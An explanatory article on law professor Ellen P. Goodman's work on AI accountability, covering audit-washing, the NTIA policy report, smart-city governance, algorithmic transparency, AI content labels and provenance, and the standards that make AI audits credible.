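# Ellen P. Goodman on AI accountability, audits and the NTIA policy report

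## Goodman's career and how she came to AI audits

Ellen P. Goodman is an American law professor who works on information law, which covers data, media, communications networks and, more recently, decisions that software makes about people. In AI policy she is known mainly for two works. She and Julia Trehu wrote a 2022 paper on "audit-washing", the use of weak audits to claim credit for safety that nobody has properly tested. She was then principal author of the *AI Accountability Policy Report*, published in March 2024 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. Both works are about who should check the claims that companies and public bodies make about their AI systems, and by what standard.

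Goodman came to AI audits from telecommunications. According to the CV published by Rutgers Law School, she joined Covington & Burling, a Washington law firm, in 1993, where she advised communications companies on American and European rules and litigated challenges to communications regulations. She moved to Rutgers in 2003 but kept a role at the firm until 2009. She spent 2010–11 as a visiting scholar at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks. She co-founded the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law and was also a senior fellow of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank on transatlantic policy. Her articles from the 2000s deal with spectrum auctions, public broadcasting and hidden advertising, and there are none on algorithms in the list until the late 2010s.

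In 2022 Goodman took leave to become the NTIA's Senior Advisor for Algorithmic Justice. Rutgers Law School announced that she would lead the agency's work on AI governance. She had left the post by 26 April 2024, when the Technology Policy Institute's podcast *AI Accountability Policy with Ellen P. Goodman* (2024) introduced her as having recently held it. She was a visiting professor at Yale Law School in 2024. Her 2025 CV lists a post as AI adviser to Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro and a book, *Algorithmic City*, under contract with Oxford University Press.

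### The NTIA and federal AI policy under Biden

The NTIA, part of the Department of Commerce, advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. It does not regulate AI, and it cannot order a company to open a system for inspection or fine one that refuses. Its reports are advice to those who do hold such powers: the president, Congress and enforcement bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission. Goodman spent about a year on the project with a team there, gathering views from industry and the public, according to Rutgers University's *Law Professor Authors Report Guiding Federal AI Regulation*. In that interview, she compared AI to software and electricity and wanted policy to manage its harms, but did not think anyone could "stand in the way of advancing technology and yell stop".

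The federal government issued three documents on AI around the time of her work. The White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It had no legal force and set out five principles, among them protection from algorithmic discrimination and a right to know when an automated system is in use. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency, issued its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to how an organisation can find, measure and handle the risks of its AI systems. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the very largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The threshold was so high that no model was publicly known to have reached it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

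While Goodman was at the NTIA, federal policy often recommended testing AI systems but rarely required private companies to do it. No general statute specified who had to examine an AI system before it was used on job applicants, tenants or patients, or what the examiner had to look for.

### What an AI audit is

An AI audit, or algorithmic audit, examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. If a company sells software for ranking job applications and a hospital uses it to decide whom to interview, the company is the system's developer and the hospital is its deployer.

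An auditor might apply the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group, regulators treat the gap as a sign of possible discrimination. If the software puts forward 60 of 200 male applicants and 42 of 200 female applicants, the rates are 30% and 21%. The second is 70% of the first, so the tool fails. Another auditor could check whether the applicants the tool ranks highly turn out to be good at the job, or whether the hospital tells people that software ranked them. A third could ignore the rankings and inspect the developer's records of where the training data came from. The tool could pass one of these audits and fail another, so saying only that a system "passed an audit" tells readers very little.

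It also matters who conducts the audit. In a first-party audit, the developer's own staff test the system. They can see everything, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. In a second-party audit, the developer hires an outside firm, which relies on the developer for both access and payment. A third-party auditor has no contract with the company. For example, a university researcher might send the hospital pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then compare how many invitations each name receives. The researcher has no financial reason to be lenient, but usually cannot see the code or the data.

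These labels have different meanings in industrial quality management, where a second-party audit is a customer's check on a supplier, and a certification firm that the supplier pays counts as a third party. Here, the paid certifier is a second party.

AI assurance is the wider term for all the practices that give other people grounds to trust a system, including audits, certificates and the assessment of likely effects that a hospital might commission before it buys. A hospital manager who has never seen the software's code relies on some form of assurance, whether good or bad.

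### The Toronto waterfront

Goodman's interest in checking automated systems grew out of research on cities. In 2018 she and Robert Brauneis, another law professor, published a study of how much the public can find out about the algorithms that governments use. Her next large project was with Julia Powles, a technology law scholar at the University of Western Australia. *Urbanism Under Google* (Goodman and Powles, 2019) covers the first eighteen months of Sidewalk Toronto, in which Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, proposed to plan, wire and partly run a piece of the city.

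The site was Quayside, a twelve-acre plot that belonged mostly to Waterfront Toronto, a development corporation that the Canadian, Ontario and Toronto governments had set up in 2001. In March 2017 the corporation called for an "innovation and funding partner" and gave bidders six weeks, and Sidewalk won. Ontario's auditor general later found that the corporation's board had only days to study the first agreement, with the prime minister, the premier and the mayor already due to announce the deal. The partners kept the text from the public for nine and a half months and released it on the day a second agreement replaced it.

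The terms explain some of the secrecy. The call for bids had promised that the contract would not be exclusive, but both agreements barred Waterfront Toronto from exploring any other development of the whole eastern waterfront, about 880 acres, while they were in force. Governments were spending C$1.25 billion on flood protection so that land could be built on, compared with about US$50 million from Sidewalk. In February 2019, reporters revealed that Sidewalk hoped to finance a rail line there in return for a share of property taxes and developer charges.

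The loudest dispute was over data. In October 2018 Sidewalk proposed a trust to govern what it called "Urban Data", a category that did not exist in Canadian law and included data from streets, shops and even rented flats. Once a collector had removed names from the data, anyone could use it by default, and collectors would certify their own compliance without substantive review. Within days Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner and the project's most prominent privacy adviser, resigned. She said that Sidewalk had broken a promise to remove identities at the point of collection.

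Goodman and Powles sort the dangers of such a project into privatization, platformization and domination. They use privatization to mean a private firm taking over rule-making, as well as the sale of public land. Sidewalk wanted to replace ordinary zoning, which keeps factories away from homes, with limits on noise, smoke and traffic that sensors would enforce. Whoever ran the sensors would in practice decide when a neighbour had broken the law. Sidewalk also planned rubbish chutes that could distinguish recycling from waste and charge households accordingly. The company would apparently hold the resulting data, and the city would see it through an app, like any other customer.

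Platformization turns city life into a stream of transactions, with space allocated to whatever use is most in demand at that moment. Goodman and Powles give the example of a playing field. If at any given moment more people want to play soccer than to reseed the grass, the system will keep allocating the field to soccer. It cannot register needs that nobody is expressing right now, or the needs of people whom the sensors do not count.

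Domination means that a city loses the power to say no. The article's example is Google Fiber, an earlier Alphabet broadband venture. Kansas City gave the company free use of public assets, and the service then went to the richer neighbourhoods, where demand was higher. Louisville let it bury cable in very shallow trenches. When the company left the city in 2019, it left cracked streets and agreed to pay $3.84 million for repairs. Goodman and Powles concede that Kansas City got better broadband, but they object that both cities gave away control of their streets without gaining any power over the company in return.

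The account of the deal-making is the strongest part of the article because it rests largely on the contracts and the auditor general's findings. The three dangers are much more speculative. They come mostly from a close reading of Sidewalk's bid and its executives' talks, and nobody could compare them with a working district. Sidewalk withdrew in May 2020, citing the financial uncertainty of the pandemic, as *Can a Smart City Exist as Commons* recounts. In *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable*, Botero Arcila (2025) calls the project the most notable failure of its kind. But she also credits smart-city technology with better services and with data that help local officials learn from their own policies. Goodman and Powles say little about these benefits.

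The article discusses audits only near the end, and under other names. It lists steps Toronto might have taken earlier, including an impact assessment for every proposed service, an independent review of each one, small trials before wide use, and city control of any data trust. Goodman and Powles doubt that any of this would suffice once the basic design was in place, and would rather cities refuse to give one company the central role. That seems largely right, because a reviewer can establish whether a rubbish chute sorts waste correctly and whether its records expose a household's habits, but can't settle the political question of whether a private company should own those records.

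### Automated decisions and democratic ones

Goodman's chapter *Smart City Ethics*, in the 2020 *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, applies the same three headings to smart cities in general. Goodman starts from the premise that data now shape the physical city as well as its services. Data flows can alter how a street or park is laid out, and predictive algorithms can tailor a person's opportunities for housing or education to a digital profile. She asks how much power over urban space the public should cede to private developers, with how much oversight, and for what return on public assets. The Toronto article had already described how democracy suffers when nobody can tell whether the city or a company is running the system. Planning stops looking like politics, and residents do not know where to take an objection.

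Goodman's two-part essay on Boston, which opens with *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change* in The Regulatory Review, suggests that private companies are not the only source of trouble. In 2017 the city's public schools held a contest for an algorithm to redraw bus routes and school start times, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. The project involved no land grab or secret contract, and many parents shared its aims: later mornings for teenagers, lower costs and a fairer spread of the good time slots, which had tended to go to whiter and wealthier schools.

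School officials tested the new timetable for unequal effects by race, and it did well, according to the second part of the essay, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Under the old timetable, the desirable start between 8 and 9 a.m. was the most common one only for white students, and only 39% of them had it. Under the new one, about 54% of students in every major racial group would have had it. But the plan would also have moved 84% of start times, some by two hours or more. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against it. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed it, arguing that poorer families were the least able to rearrange their days. Boston dropped the timetable and kept the bus routes.

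The officials' test fits the definition of an audit, though Goodman does not call it one. The deployer examined its own system against a stated criterion, and the system passed. The test settled nothing because the criterion itself was in dispute. Fairness could mean an equal share of good start times, an equal share of the disruption, or times that followed each family's needs, and the district never worked out which it meant. About 10,000 people had taken part in the consultation, but hardly anyone had been able to try the model and see how a different balance would change their own mornings. Goodman proposed that when a city buys an algorithm, the purchase should include the means to explain it and a way for people to contest the result. She acknowledged that some families might have rejected the change however well the city explained it.

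After these papers her work turned more practical. She served on a Pittsburgh task force drafting guidance for the city on its use of algorithms. Her institute and MuckRock, a group that helps people obtain government records, built a public database of the algorithms that American public bodies use, so that outsiders could, as she told Rutgers Law School, "peer inside black box applications". In April 2021 she co-led a workshop on algorithmic auditing with the Carnegie UK Trust. The audit-washing paper came out in 2022, the year she went to the NTIA.

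## What disclosure and labels can achieve

Goodman wants more disclosure about AI systems, but she does not think disclosure alone makes anyone accountable. She told the Technology Policy Institute that accountability exists only when choices have consequences. In a September 2024 podcast with Jakub Kraus, *Ellen P. Goodman on AI Accountability Policy*, she said these consequences usually come from the market, regulators or lawsuits. She gave the example of someone whom an AI system has treated unfairly in a job application. American law already forbids discrimination in hiring, but the applicant may never learn that the employer used software, and a lawyer without access to the data will struggle to prove that the software discriminated. Disclosure would make a lawsuit possible but would not guarantee that the applicant wins.

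### Forty-two requests for public records

Several years earlier, Goodman had tried to find out how much governments would disclose. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), she and Brauneis, both law professors, filed 42 open-records requests in 23 states. They asked about six predictive programs that state and local governments used for tasks such as deciding which defendants to release before trial, which reports of child neglect to investigate, where to send police patrols and how to rate teachers. They wanted to learn what policy judgments each program contained and whether an outsider could tell if it was useful and fair.

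Policy judgments in software are easy to miss because they look like technical settings. Suppose a program estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. If the court detains everyone with a risk above 20%, it will jail many people who would have turned up. If it raises the threshold to 40%, it will release more people who then fail to appear. Someone has to judge how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one missed hearing. This can't be determined from data, and a vendor may have made the judgment without telling the court.

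In almost every case, the replies gave Brauneis and Goodman too little information to judge the program. Some agencies cited trade secrets or confidentiality agreements with the vendor. Brauneis and Goodman thought many of these claims were too broad, but they saw a bigger obstacle in the fact that agencies often had nothing useful to hand over. The agencies had not recorded the program's goals or whether it was meeting them, and vendors had not told the agencies how they built it. The main exception was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where academics had developed the child-welfare tool and documented how they did it.

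Six programs are too few to show how common the problem was across American government, and a poor reply to a records request does not prove that no record exists. But the finding means that a transparency law would need to require governments to write documents as well as release them.

Brauneis and Goodman therefore listed eight kinds of information that agencies should record and publish:

- the program's general goal and how the agency applies it;
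- the data that were relevant and available;
- any data the designers decided to leave out;
- exactly what the program predicts;
- the analytic techniques it uses;
- the main policy choices behind it;
- the results of validation studies and audits;
- an explanation of the algorithm and its outputs.

The Allegheny tool shows why the fourth item matters. In its original form, the tool predicted whether someone would report the family again, or whether the authorities would place the child in foster care. It did not predict abuse, which no database records reliably. Reports and foster placements depend partly on how neighbours and officials treat the family, so a reader who knows only that the tool "predicts risk to children" will misunderstand its scores.

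Later federal experience suggests that a duty to publish does not guarantee good records. An executive order of December 2020 required agencies to publish inventories of the AI they use. Three years later the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed.

Even so, a duty to disclose can be useful before anyone reads the disclosures. Goodman told Kraus that drug companies once knew much less about how their products worked, until the Food and Drug Administration forced them to find out and disclose it. She doubts that the agency's system of approval before sale would suit most AI, but she likes this "information forcing" effect. It would help with the gap that she and Brauneis found, because a city that must publish its reasons for using an algorithm must first work out what they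 are.

### Code, complexity and trade secrets

Goodman mostly agrees with the common objection to transparency that code explains very little. In *Revealing Algorithmic Rankers* (2016), she and the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich argued that people may not understand a ranking even if they have the full formula behind it. For example, an employer might give equal weight to a written test and an interview, each marked out of 100. If all the applicants score between 89 and 91 on the test but between 40 and 95 in the interview, the interview will decide almost the whole ranking, although the published formula makes the two look equally important. To see this, an applicant needs to know about the other applicants' marks as well as the formula.

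The problem is much worse for a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings that nobody can read as a list of reasons. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* offers a partial answer for public bodies. It argues that an agency can meet the legal demand for reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning, without coming close to total transparency. Brauneis and Goodman similarly wrote that agencies would not usually need to release code. But an agency can honestly explain a program's purpose and design and still not know that it fails for one group of people. Somebody has to test the program to find that out, and the audits that interest Goodman are a way to do so.

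The same point weakens the trade-secret objection. Most of the eight items concern what the agency wanted, chose and found when it checked, so publishing them will rarely help a competitor much. Brauneis and Goodman wanted agencies and courts to treat trade secrecy as a narrow exception to open-records law, and wanted contractors to tell the agency enough about how they developed the algorithm. Bunnell (2021) proposed an Algorithmic Transparency Commission in each state or locality to regulate the algorithms that public bodies use while protecting companies' proprietary information. This could work well where a vendor has a real secret, but the commission would still need the power to make agencies keep records, or it would find the same empty files.

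### Telling audiences who paid

Goodman argued for labels before she worked on algorithms. *Stealth Marketing and Editorial Integrity* (2006) deals with advertisers who pay to pass off their messages as ordinary content. The classic example is payola, in which a record company secretly pays a radio station to play a song. American broadcasters have had to disclose such payments for nearly a century, but the law did not cover blogs or video games, and Goodman proposed extending it to other media.

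Drawing on the economist Ronald Coase and the social theorist Jürgen Habermas, Goodman argues that the harm of hidden advertising is to the public discussion on which democracy depends, rather than to consumers tricked into buying bad products. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2007), in notes on a talk Goodman gave about related work, recorded Goodman's view that hidden sponsorship destroys trust in sincerity, and called this a "discourse harm". On this view, a secretly paid review does damage even if it is accurate and the product is excellent, because readers learn to suspect honest reviews too.

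Eric Goldman, another law professor, asked in a reply, *Stealth Risks of Regulating Stealth Marketing* (2007), whether people's distrust of marketing wrongly affects how they judge content. He also warned about the adverse effects of "noisy" disclosures. A label may lead readers to dismiss a paid review even if it is accurate. *Mandated Disclosure in Literary Hybrid Speech* (2013) examined three assumptions behind sponsorship law as applied to sponsored literature and judged them naive, mistaken or otherwise indefensible.

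The 2006 article is about paid messages, and applying it to AI labels goes beyond what Goodman argued. Its argument fits some uses of AI well, such as a chatbot recommending a hotel because the hotel paid, which is payola. A network of automated accounts posing as worried citizens also corrupts discussion in the way she describes. The argument fits an AI-edited photograph much less well. Readers can infer from a sponsorship label that someone had a motive to mislead them, but an AI label only identifies a tool that honest and dishonest people both use. Goldman's worry about unfair distrust therefore applies more strongly to AI labels than it did to advertising.

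### Slowing the spread

By 2020 Goodman thought labels could not do enough on their own. In *Digital Information Fidelity and Friction*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University that became a law review article in 2021, she treated the problem as systemic. Earlier disclosure rules were designed for newspapers and broadcasters, where printing costs, schedules and editors slowed messages down. Social media platforms removed most of these obstacles and built software that promotes whatever people react to. Telling users who paid for a post does not change this. She wanted platforms to reveal more about how they amplify content, and she wanted to restore some "friction", for example through delays or limits on how fast a message can spread.

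WhatsApp's limits on forwarding are an example of friction. A user who can forward a message to only five chats at once has to make more effort to reach a thousand people. Because nobody has to decide whether the message is true, such a rule is easier to defend on free speech grounds than an official verdict on the message's content. But it also slows accurate messages, such as flood warnings, as much as it slows hoaxes.

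Goodman told Kraus that AI-generated content is an "acceleration and intensification" of problems that the internet had already created. If so, friction should help against a flood of synthetic posts for the same reason that it helps against rumours written by people, though this extends her argument. Friction would do nothing about a fake video that a blackmailer sends to one victim.

### What labels do to readers

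In *The Impact of Twitter Labels on Misinformation Spread and User Engagement*, Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman (2022) went on to study the warning labels that Twitter put on Donald Trump's false tweets about the 2020 election. They separated labels that called a claim false or disputed from labels that only offered more information, and measured how strongly each label rebutted the tweet and how closely its words and topic matched the tweet's. Then they compared likes, retweets, quote tweets and replies.

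Overall, adding a label did not change how likely users were to share or engage with a tweet. But labels that overlapped with the tweet's wording and topic did reduce engagement, and stronger rebuttals were associated with less toxic replies. This suggests that a warning about the specific claim is more useful than a general link to election information. However, one famous politician's followers are not typical readers, and because Twitter chose which tweets to label, the study cannot isolate the effect of a label as cleanly as an experiment could.

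Goodman's next study, with Tom Dobber and three other researchers (2023), examined how credible people found the message and source of political advertisements that carried traffic-light labels about their truthfulness. Credibility is different from willingness to share, since people sometimes share things they doubt. Because nobody has to check an advertisement's claims to apply a "made with AI" label, it is easier to apply than a traffic-light label but much less informative.

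Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label reading "false". Participants tended to assume that AI had written the whole item without supervision. The extra doubt is useful when a headline is false, but a label also makes readers doubt an accurate story that a newspaper used AI to tidy up.

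Goodman, Williams and Hendrix reached a similar conclusion about labels in *Synthetic Media Policy* (2025), which summarises a roundtable of technical and legal experts in Washington, so not every point in it is Goodman's own. According to the report, research on fact-checking labels shows modest effects on the spread of disinformation, as well as an "implied truth effect", in which readers take the absence of a warning as a sign that a post is accurate. There was less research on AI labels. The report also points out that synthetic content isn't necessarily false, since a language model can make a correct chart, and that a photograph can be misleading because of how it was cropped, even if no AI was used.

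This creates a dilemma for lawmakers. Within 90 days of an election, Arizona requires a disclosure on any image or recording of a person that someone has digitally created or intentionally altered. The rule is fairly easy to apply, but it can catch harmless edits. Indiana lets a candidate sue over altered media only if they give a materially inaccurate picture and a reasonable person could not tell they were altered. That comes closer to the harm, but someone has to judge each case. Goodman made the same point to Kraus with an example from 2024, when Elon Musk reposted a deepfake of Kamala Harris without identifying it as synthetic. X's rules banned unlabelled fakes that might deceive, and Musk replied that this one was obviously a parody.

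Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, argues that several benefits together justify labelling synthetic content, including better knowledge for audiences and more respect for individual expression. That seems plausible for realistic video of real people, since viewers often need to know that a machine made it. Labelling text is harder to defend. As Goodman has observed, AI assistants are now part of ordinary writing and legal research tools, and it is unclear how much help should make a text count as synthetic.

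### Watermarks, signatures and a default of distrust

Labels depend on knowing where content came from, which is called its provenance. Goodman complains that people use the word for very different things. Copyright holders want to trace an AI output back to the works used in training, so that they can ask about consent and payment. Platforms mostly want to know whether a machine made a picture. A journalist may want the picture's whole history, including whether someone merged it with another image.

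An AI developer can watermark content by hiding a signal in everything its model produces. An image generator, for example, might adjust pixels in a pattern too faint for people to see but that a detector can find. Authentication instead lets the producer of a genuine picture vouch for it. A camera attaches a record of how it took the photograph and signs that record with a secret cryptographic key, and editing software can add a signed entry for each change. Anyone can then use a matching public key to check that the file and its history are intact. The best-known authentication standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe and Microsoft helped found.

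Goodman sees value in watermarks but lists several weaknesses. People can strip them, or forge them so that a real picture looks synthetic. A screenshot posted elsewhere may lose the watermark. It is also hard to make users of openly available models keep watermarks switched on. So a missing watermark proves almost nothing. A valid signature establishes who vouched for a file, although the scene could still be staged or the caption false.

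Signatures also fit people's incentives better, because news organisations and insurers want others to trust their pictures, while fraudsters don't want to label their fakes. California's AB 853, which became law in October 2025, requires camera and phone makers to let users attach provenance data to what they record, starting with devices produced for sale in 2028.

Goodman discussed this shift in a September 2024 keynote, which the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law (2024) announced as "Default to Distrust", and in an article, *Synthetic Content: Default to Distrust* (2025). In the September 2024 podcast, she said that with authentication "you can kind of assume that the default is synthetic". She thought authentication was probably more robust than watermarking but gave "a much more limited set of signals".

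That limit could hurt people with genuine evidence. If viewers distrust everything unsigned, an officer's lawyer can dismiss a bystander's real video of a police shooting because it was filmed on an old phone that didn't sign it. The roundtable report connects such cases to the "liar's dividend", the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron's term for guilty people's ability to dismiss genuine evidence as fake once convincing fakes are common. Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Holding the Line*, describe how synthetic content keeps getting cheaper and more convincing while verification gets harder. Blitz (2025), in *Deepfakes, Deep Skepticism, and the Privacy Dividends of a Default of Distrust*, also sees possible privacy gains from distrust.

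Perhaps the most serious objection is that many people do not care whether content is real. In August 2025 the television host Chris Cuomo attacked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez over a fake video of her that was labeled as an AI-made parody. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society discussed this case and a senator's post of a fake resignation letter from the chair of the Federal Reserve, citing the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's argument that people share fakes that confirm what they already believe. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* adds that authentication fails when audiences distrust the institutions behind it.

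Goodman thinks detailed provenance should mainly serve experts, such as journalists and researchers, rather than ordinary readers. She calls this "disclosure to experts", who can examine a file's history and tell everyone else what they found. She also wants investment in these intermediaries, because the internet has weakened journalism and technology companies have supported fact-checkers only intermittently. Relying on experts is a good answer to the complaint that nobody reads labels, but it is less convincing on distrust. More money would help journalists establish what happened, but a newspaper's forensic report will not persuade a viewer who thinks newspapers lie.

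Compulsory labels also face a legal obstacle, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Goodman and colleagues describe a federal ruling against a California law on election deepfakes. The court worried that compulsory labels on parody would burden speakers and stigmatise their work. Goodman is generally impatient with companies that use free speech to resist regulation; the CV published by Rutgers Law School lists a 2016 Guardian column headed "Big pharma, tobacco, tech - how the first amendment is being abused". But the roundtable report treats the worry about parody as serious. Voluntary signatures avoid much of the difficulty because nobody has to make a statement. Goodman has also pointed to a bill that would ban people from removing provenance information that an author chose to include.

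Labels cannot prevent some harms. The roundtable report notes that people who make sexual deepfakes often label them as fake and post them on sites devoted to AI-generated material. The victim is humiliated whether or not anyone believes the images are real. In a separate paper, Fisher et al. (2024) argue that platforms should improve and enforce their existing rules on harmful content, whether a person or a machine produced it. That approach is clearly better for this kind of abuse, because the victim needs the images taken down.

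## What makes an AI audit trustworthy

An auditor can test a system that outsiders could not understand even if they had its code. For example, the auditor can run thousands of applications through hiring software and check whether it treats men and women alike, without needing the developer to explain the model. Goodman therefore thinks audits can make up for some of the limits of disclosure. But she also thinks a weak audit can be worse than none. A hospital that might have monitored whom its hiring software rejects has less reason to do so once the software has been certified.

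She made this argument in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a paper she and Julia Trehu published with the German Marshall Fund in November 2022. Goodman had joined the NTIA by then, but the paper gives her own views, not the agency's. A law journal published a later version as *Algorithmic Auditing* in 2023.

Goodman and Trehu's best evidence of false assurance comes from privacy law. When the Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often makes the company hire an outside assessor. They cite the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle, who found that passing these assessments had little to do with protecting privacy. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the same period. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals, so a company with modest goals can pass easily.

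To prevent this, Goodman and Trehu want every rule that calls for an audit to specify who conducts it, what the auditor examines, why, and how.

### Who conducts the audit and who pays

A company's own staff can catch problems before release, but Goodman and Trehu do not think an internal audit can make the company accountable to the public. Hiring an outside firm may not be enough either. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that the auditor had reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and had not independently evaluated its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. If every vendor required this, a hospital choosing between two products could not compare their audits.

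Goodman and Trehu ask for independent auditors but say little about how to get them. Raji and colleagues are more specific because they looked at how audits work in other industries. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when they were paid by the firm they audited. Car owners who can choose their own emissions tester tend to choose a lenient one. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with factories they had visited before. Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay for the audit. This is probably the most useful addition to Goodman's argument, since an honest auditor can still lose business to a more lenient one.

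Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the biggest weakness in AI auditing. Companies often say that access would expose trade secrets, but financial auditors and nursing-home inspectors see confidential records all the time. An AI company could also keep its model on its own computers and let approved auditors send it test cases.

Researchers and journalists who audit a company without a contract often have to collect data without its consent. In the United States, they have worried that this could break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge held that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under that act. Goodman and Trehu welcome the ruling but think these researchers may need more protection. That seems right, because a company can act against them without a criminal case. Facebook, for example,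 sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements.

Paid auditors have a different legal problem. Investors can sue a financial auditor who fails to spot false statements in a company's accounts, which gives the auditor a good reason to be careful. Goodman and Trehu fear that the same threat could make AI audits useless until the standards are clear, since an auditor who does not know what counts as a failure may refuse to conclude anything. Companies have legal worries too. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) interviewed ten leading figures in the field for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, and several said that companies avoid audits because the findings could be used against them in court. Goodman and Trehu mention a proposal to shield companies from liability for what their internal audits find. This would encourage companies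 to audit themselves, but it could leave the people they harmed without a remedy.

### What the auditor examines, and why

Goodman and Trehu want auditors to examine not only the software but also who chose its goals, whether anyone can overrule it and what happens to complaints. They also warn that a system can pass laboratory tests and still fail in use. For example, a hiring tool might score men and women equally in a test, but the managers using it might overrule it mostly in favour of men.

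Even a competent auditor will miss problems that nobody asked it to look for. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it began to do so only after an outside study, *Gender Shades*, exposed the problem. It then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be mistakenly matched.

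An audit's purpose matters most once the results are in. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned an audit of its effects on civil rights. Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official, led it with the lawyer Megan Cacace. In their 89-page report of July 2020, they called Facebook's decision to leave up certain posts by Donald Trump a significant setback for civil rights, and criticised how the company handled hate speech and election misinformation. Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would adopt more of the proposals, but not all.

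Goodman and Trehu accept that the auditors were independent but still see a risk of audit-washing, because the auditors had no agreed standard to apply and nobody could make Facebook act on the findings. The report also covered only the United States. "Audit-washing" is a slightly odd term here, since the report embarrassed Facebook and gave it little to take credit for. It is a better example of an accurate audit that had limited effect.

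Clients often fail to act on an audit. Of the auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed, 80% had recommended changes that the client never made, and 65% said clients had not committed to fixing problems within a set time. Only about 45 auditors answered these questions, most of the survey's respondents were American, and the researchers could not check the answers. But the auditors had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often clients ignored them.

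The Netherlands Court of Audit did much better in 2022, when it reviewed nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies. The subject had become urgent after a scandal in which the government wrongly penalised thousands of families that an algorithm had flagged for possible benefits fraud, partly because of risk factors such as dual nationality. The court chose algorithms that had a large effect on citizens or a high risk of misuse, and included both simple decision trees and image recognition. At least two auditors visited each agency. They read documents, interviewed staff and watched the algorithm in use, then let the agency supply more evidence before reaching a final judgment.

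The auditors used a published framework that covers management, data and models, privacy, computer security and ethics. Only three of the nine algorithms passed. The problems included insecure IT and algorithms outsourced to contractors.

Goodman and Trehu think this audit answers the questions of who, what and why fairly clearly, but that its methods would be hard to compare with those of similar audits elsewhere. They also doubt that a private company would open its files so readily. The Court of Audit could examine these algorithms because they belonged to the government, whereas an accounting firm that Meta hires has no comparable power.

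### By what standard

Fairness is hard to audit because reasonable definitions of it conflict. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 50 of the women and 30 of the men are qualified. If hiring software picks 30 qualified people from each group, men and women have the same chance of selection. But the software has turned away 20 qualified women and no qualified men. An auditor could pass or fail it depending on which definition of fairness they use.

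Goodman and Trehu want audit standards to be based on consensus where possible. Where there is no consensus, they want auditors to state their standards clearly. They think a company might even be able to audit itself if the standard is clear enough. Their example is Washington DC's proposed Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2021, which would have applied existing civil rights law to automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar opportunities. Businesses would have had to check their systems every year for disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for a protected group, and consult qualified outsiders. They would also have had to keep records of each decision for five years, plan how to reduce the risks they found, and report their methods and findings to the attorney general.

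The bill did not specify how to conduct the audit or require businesses to publish their reports. Goodman and Trehu acknowledge that the attorney general's staff would need enough expertise to judge the methods. They still seem too confident in self-audits, because a law can define discrimination clearly and leave a company free to decide which applicants to count, over what period, and how to handle missing data.

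In her 2024 interview with the Technology Policy Institute, Goodman said that auditors were still writing their own criteria, or checking companies against risk limits the companies had set themselves. She called this "fox guarding the henhouse". She did not object to a narrow audit with clear criteria, but did not believe any single auditor could certify a system on everything from energy use to human rights.

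Goodman also doubted that technical standards bodies, such as the engineers' association IEEE, could supply everything that was missing. They are good at agreeing on vocabulary and ways to measure reliability. But making a system fairer may require collecting more personal data, and she regards the decision about how much privacy to give up as a value judgment outside the scope of a technical standard. Companies often dominate these bodies, so she suggested public money to help civil society groups take part.

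Auditors in the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues split almost evenly on whether regulation should define exactly what an audit involves, and only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an auditing company called Parity, feared that a vague legal duty would attract dishonest firms. Cathy O'Neil, the head of ORCAA, which audited HireVue, feared that a precise definition would be too narrow. Goodman essentially shares O'Sullivan's worry. O'Neil's is also serious, but regulators can widen a narrow published standard later, whereas nobody can compare audits if each follows its own private standard.

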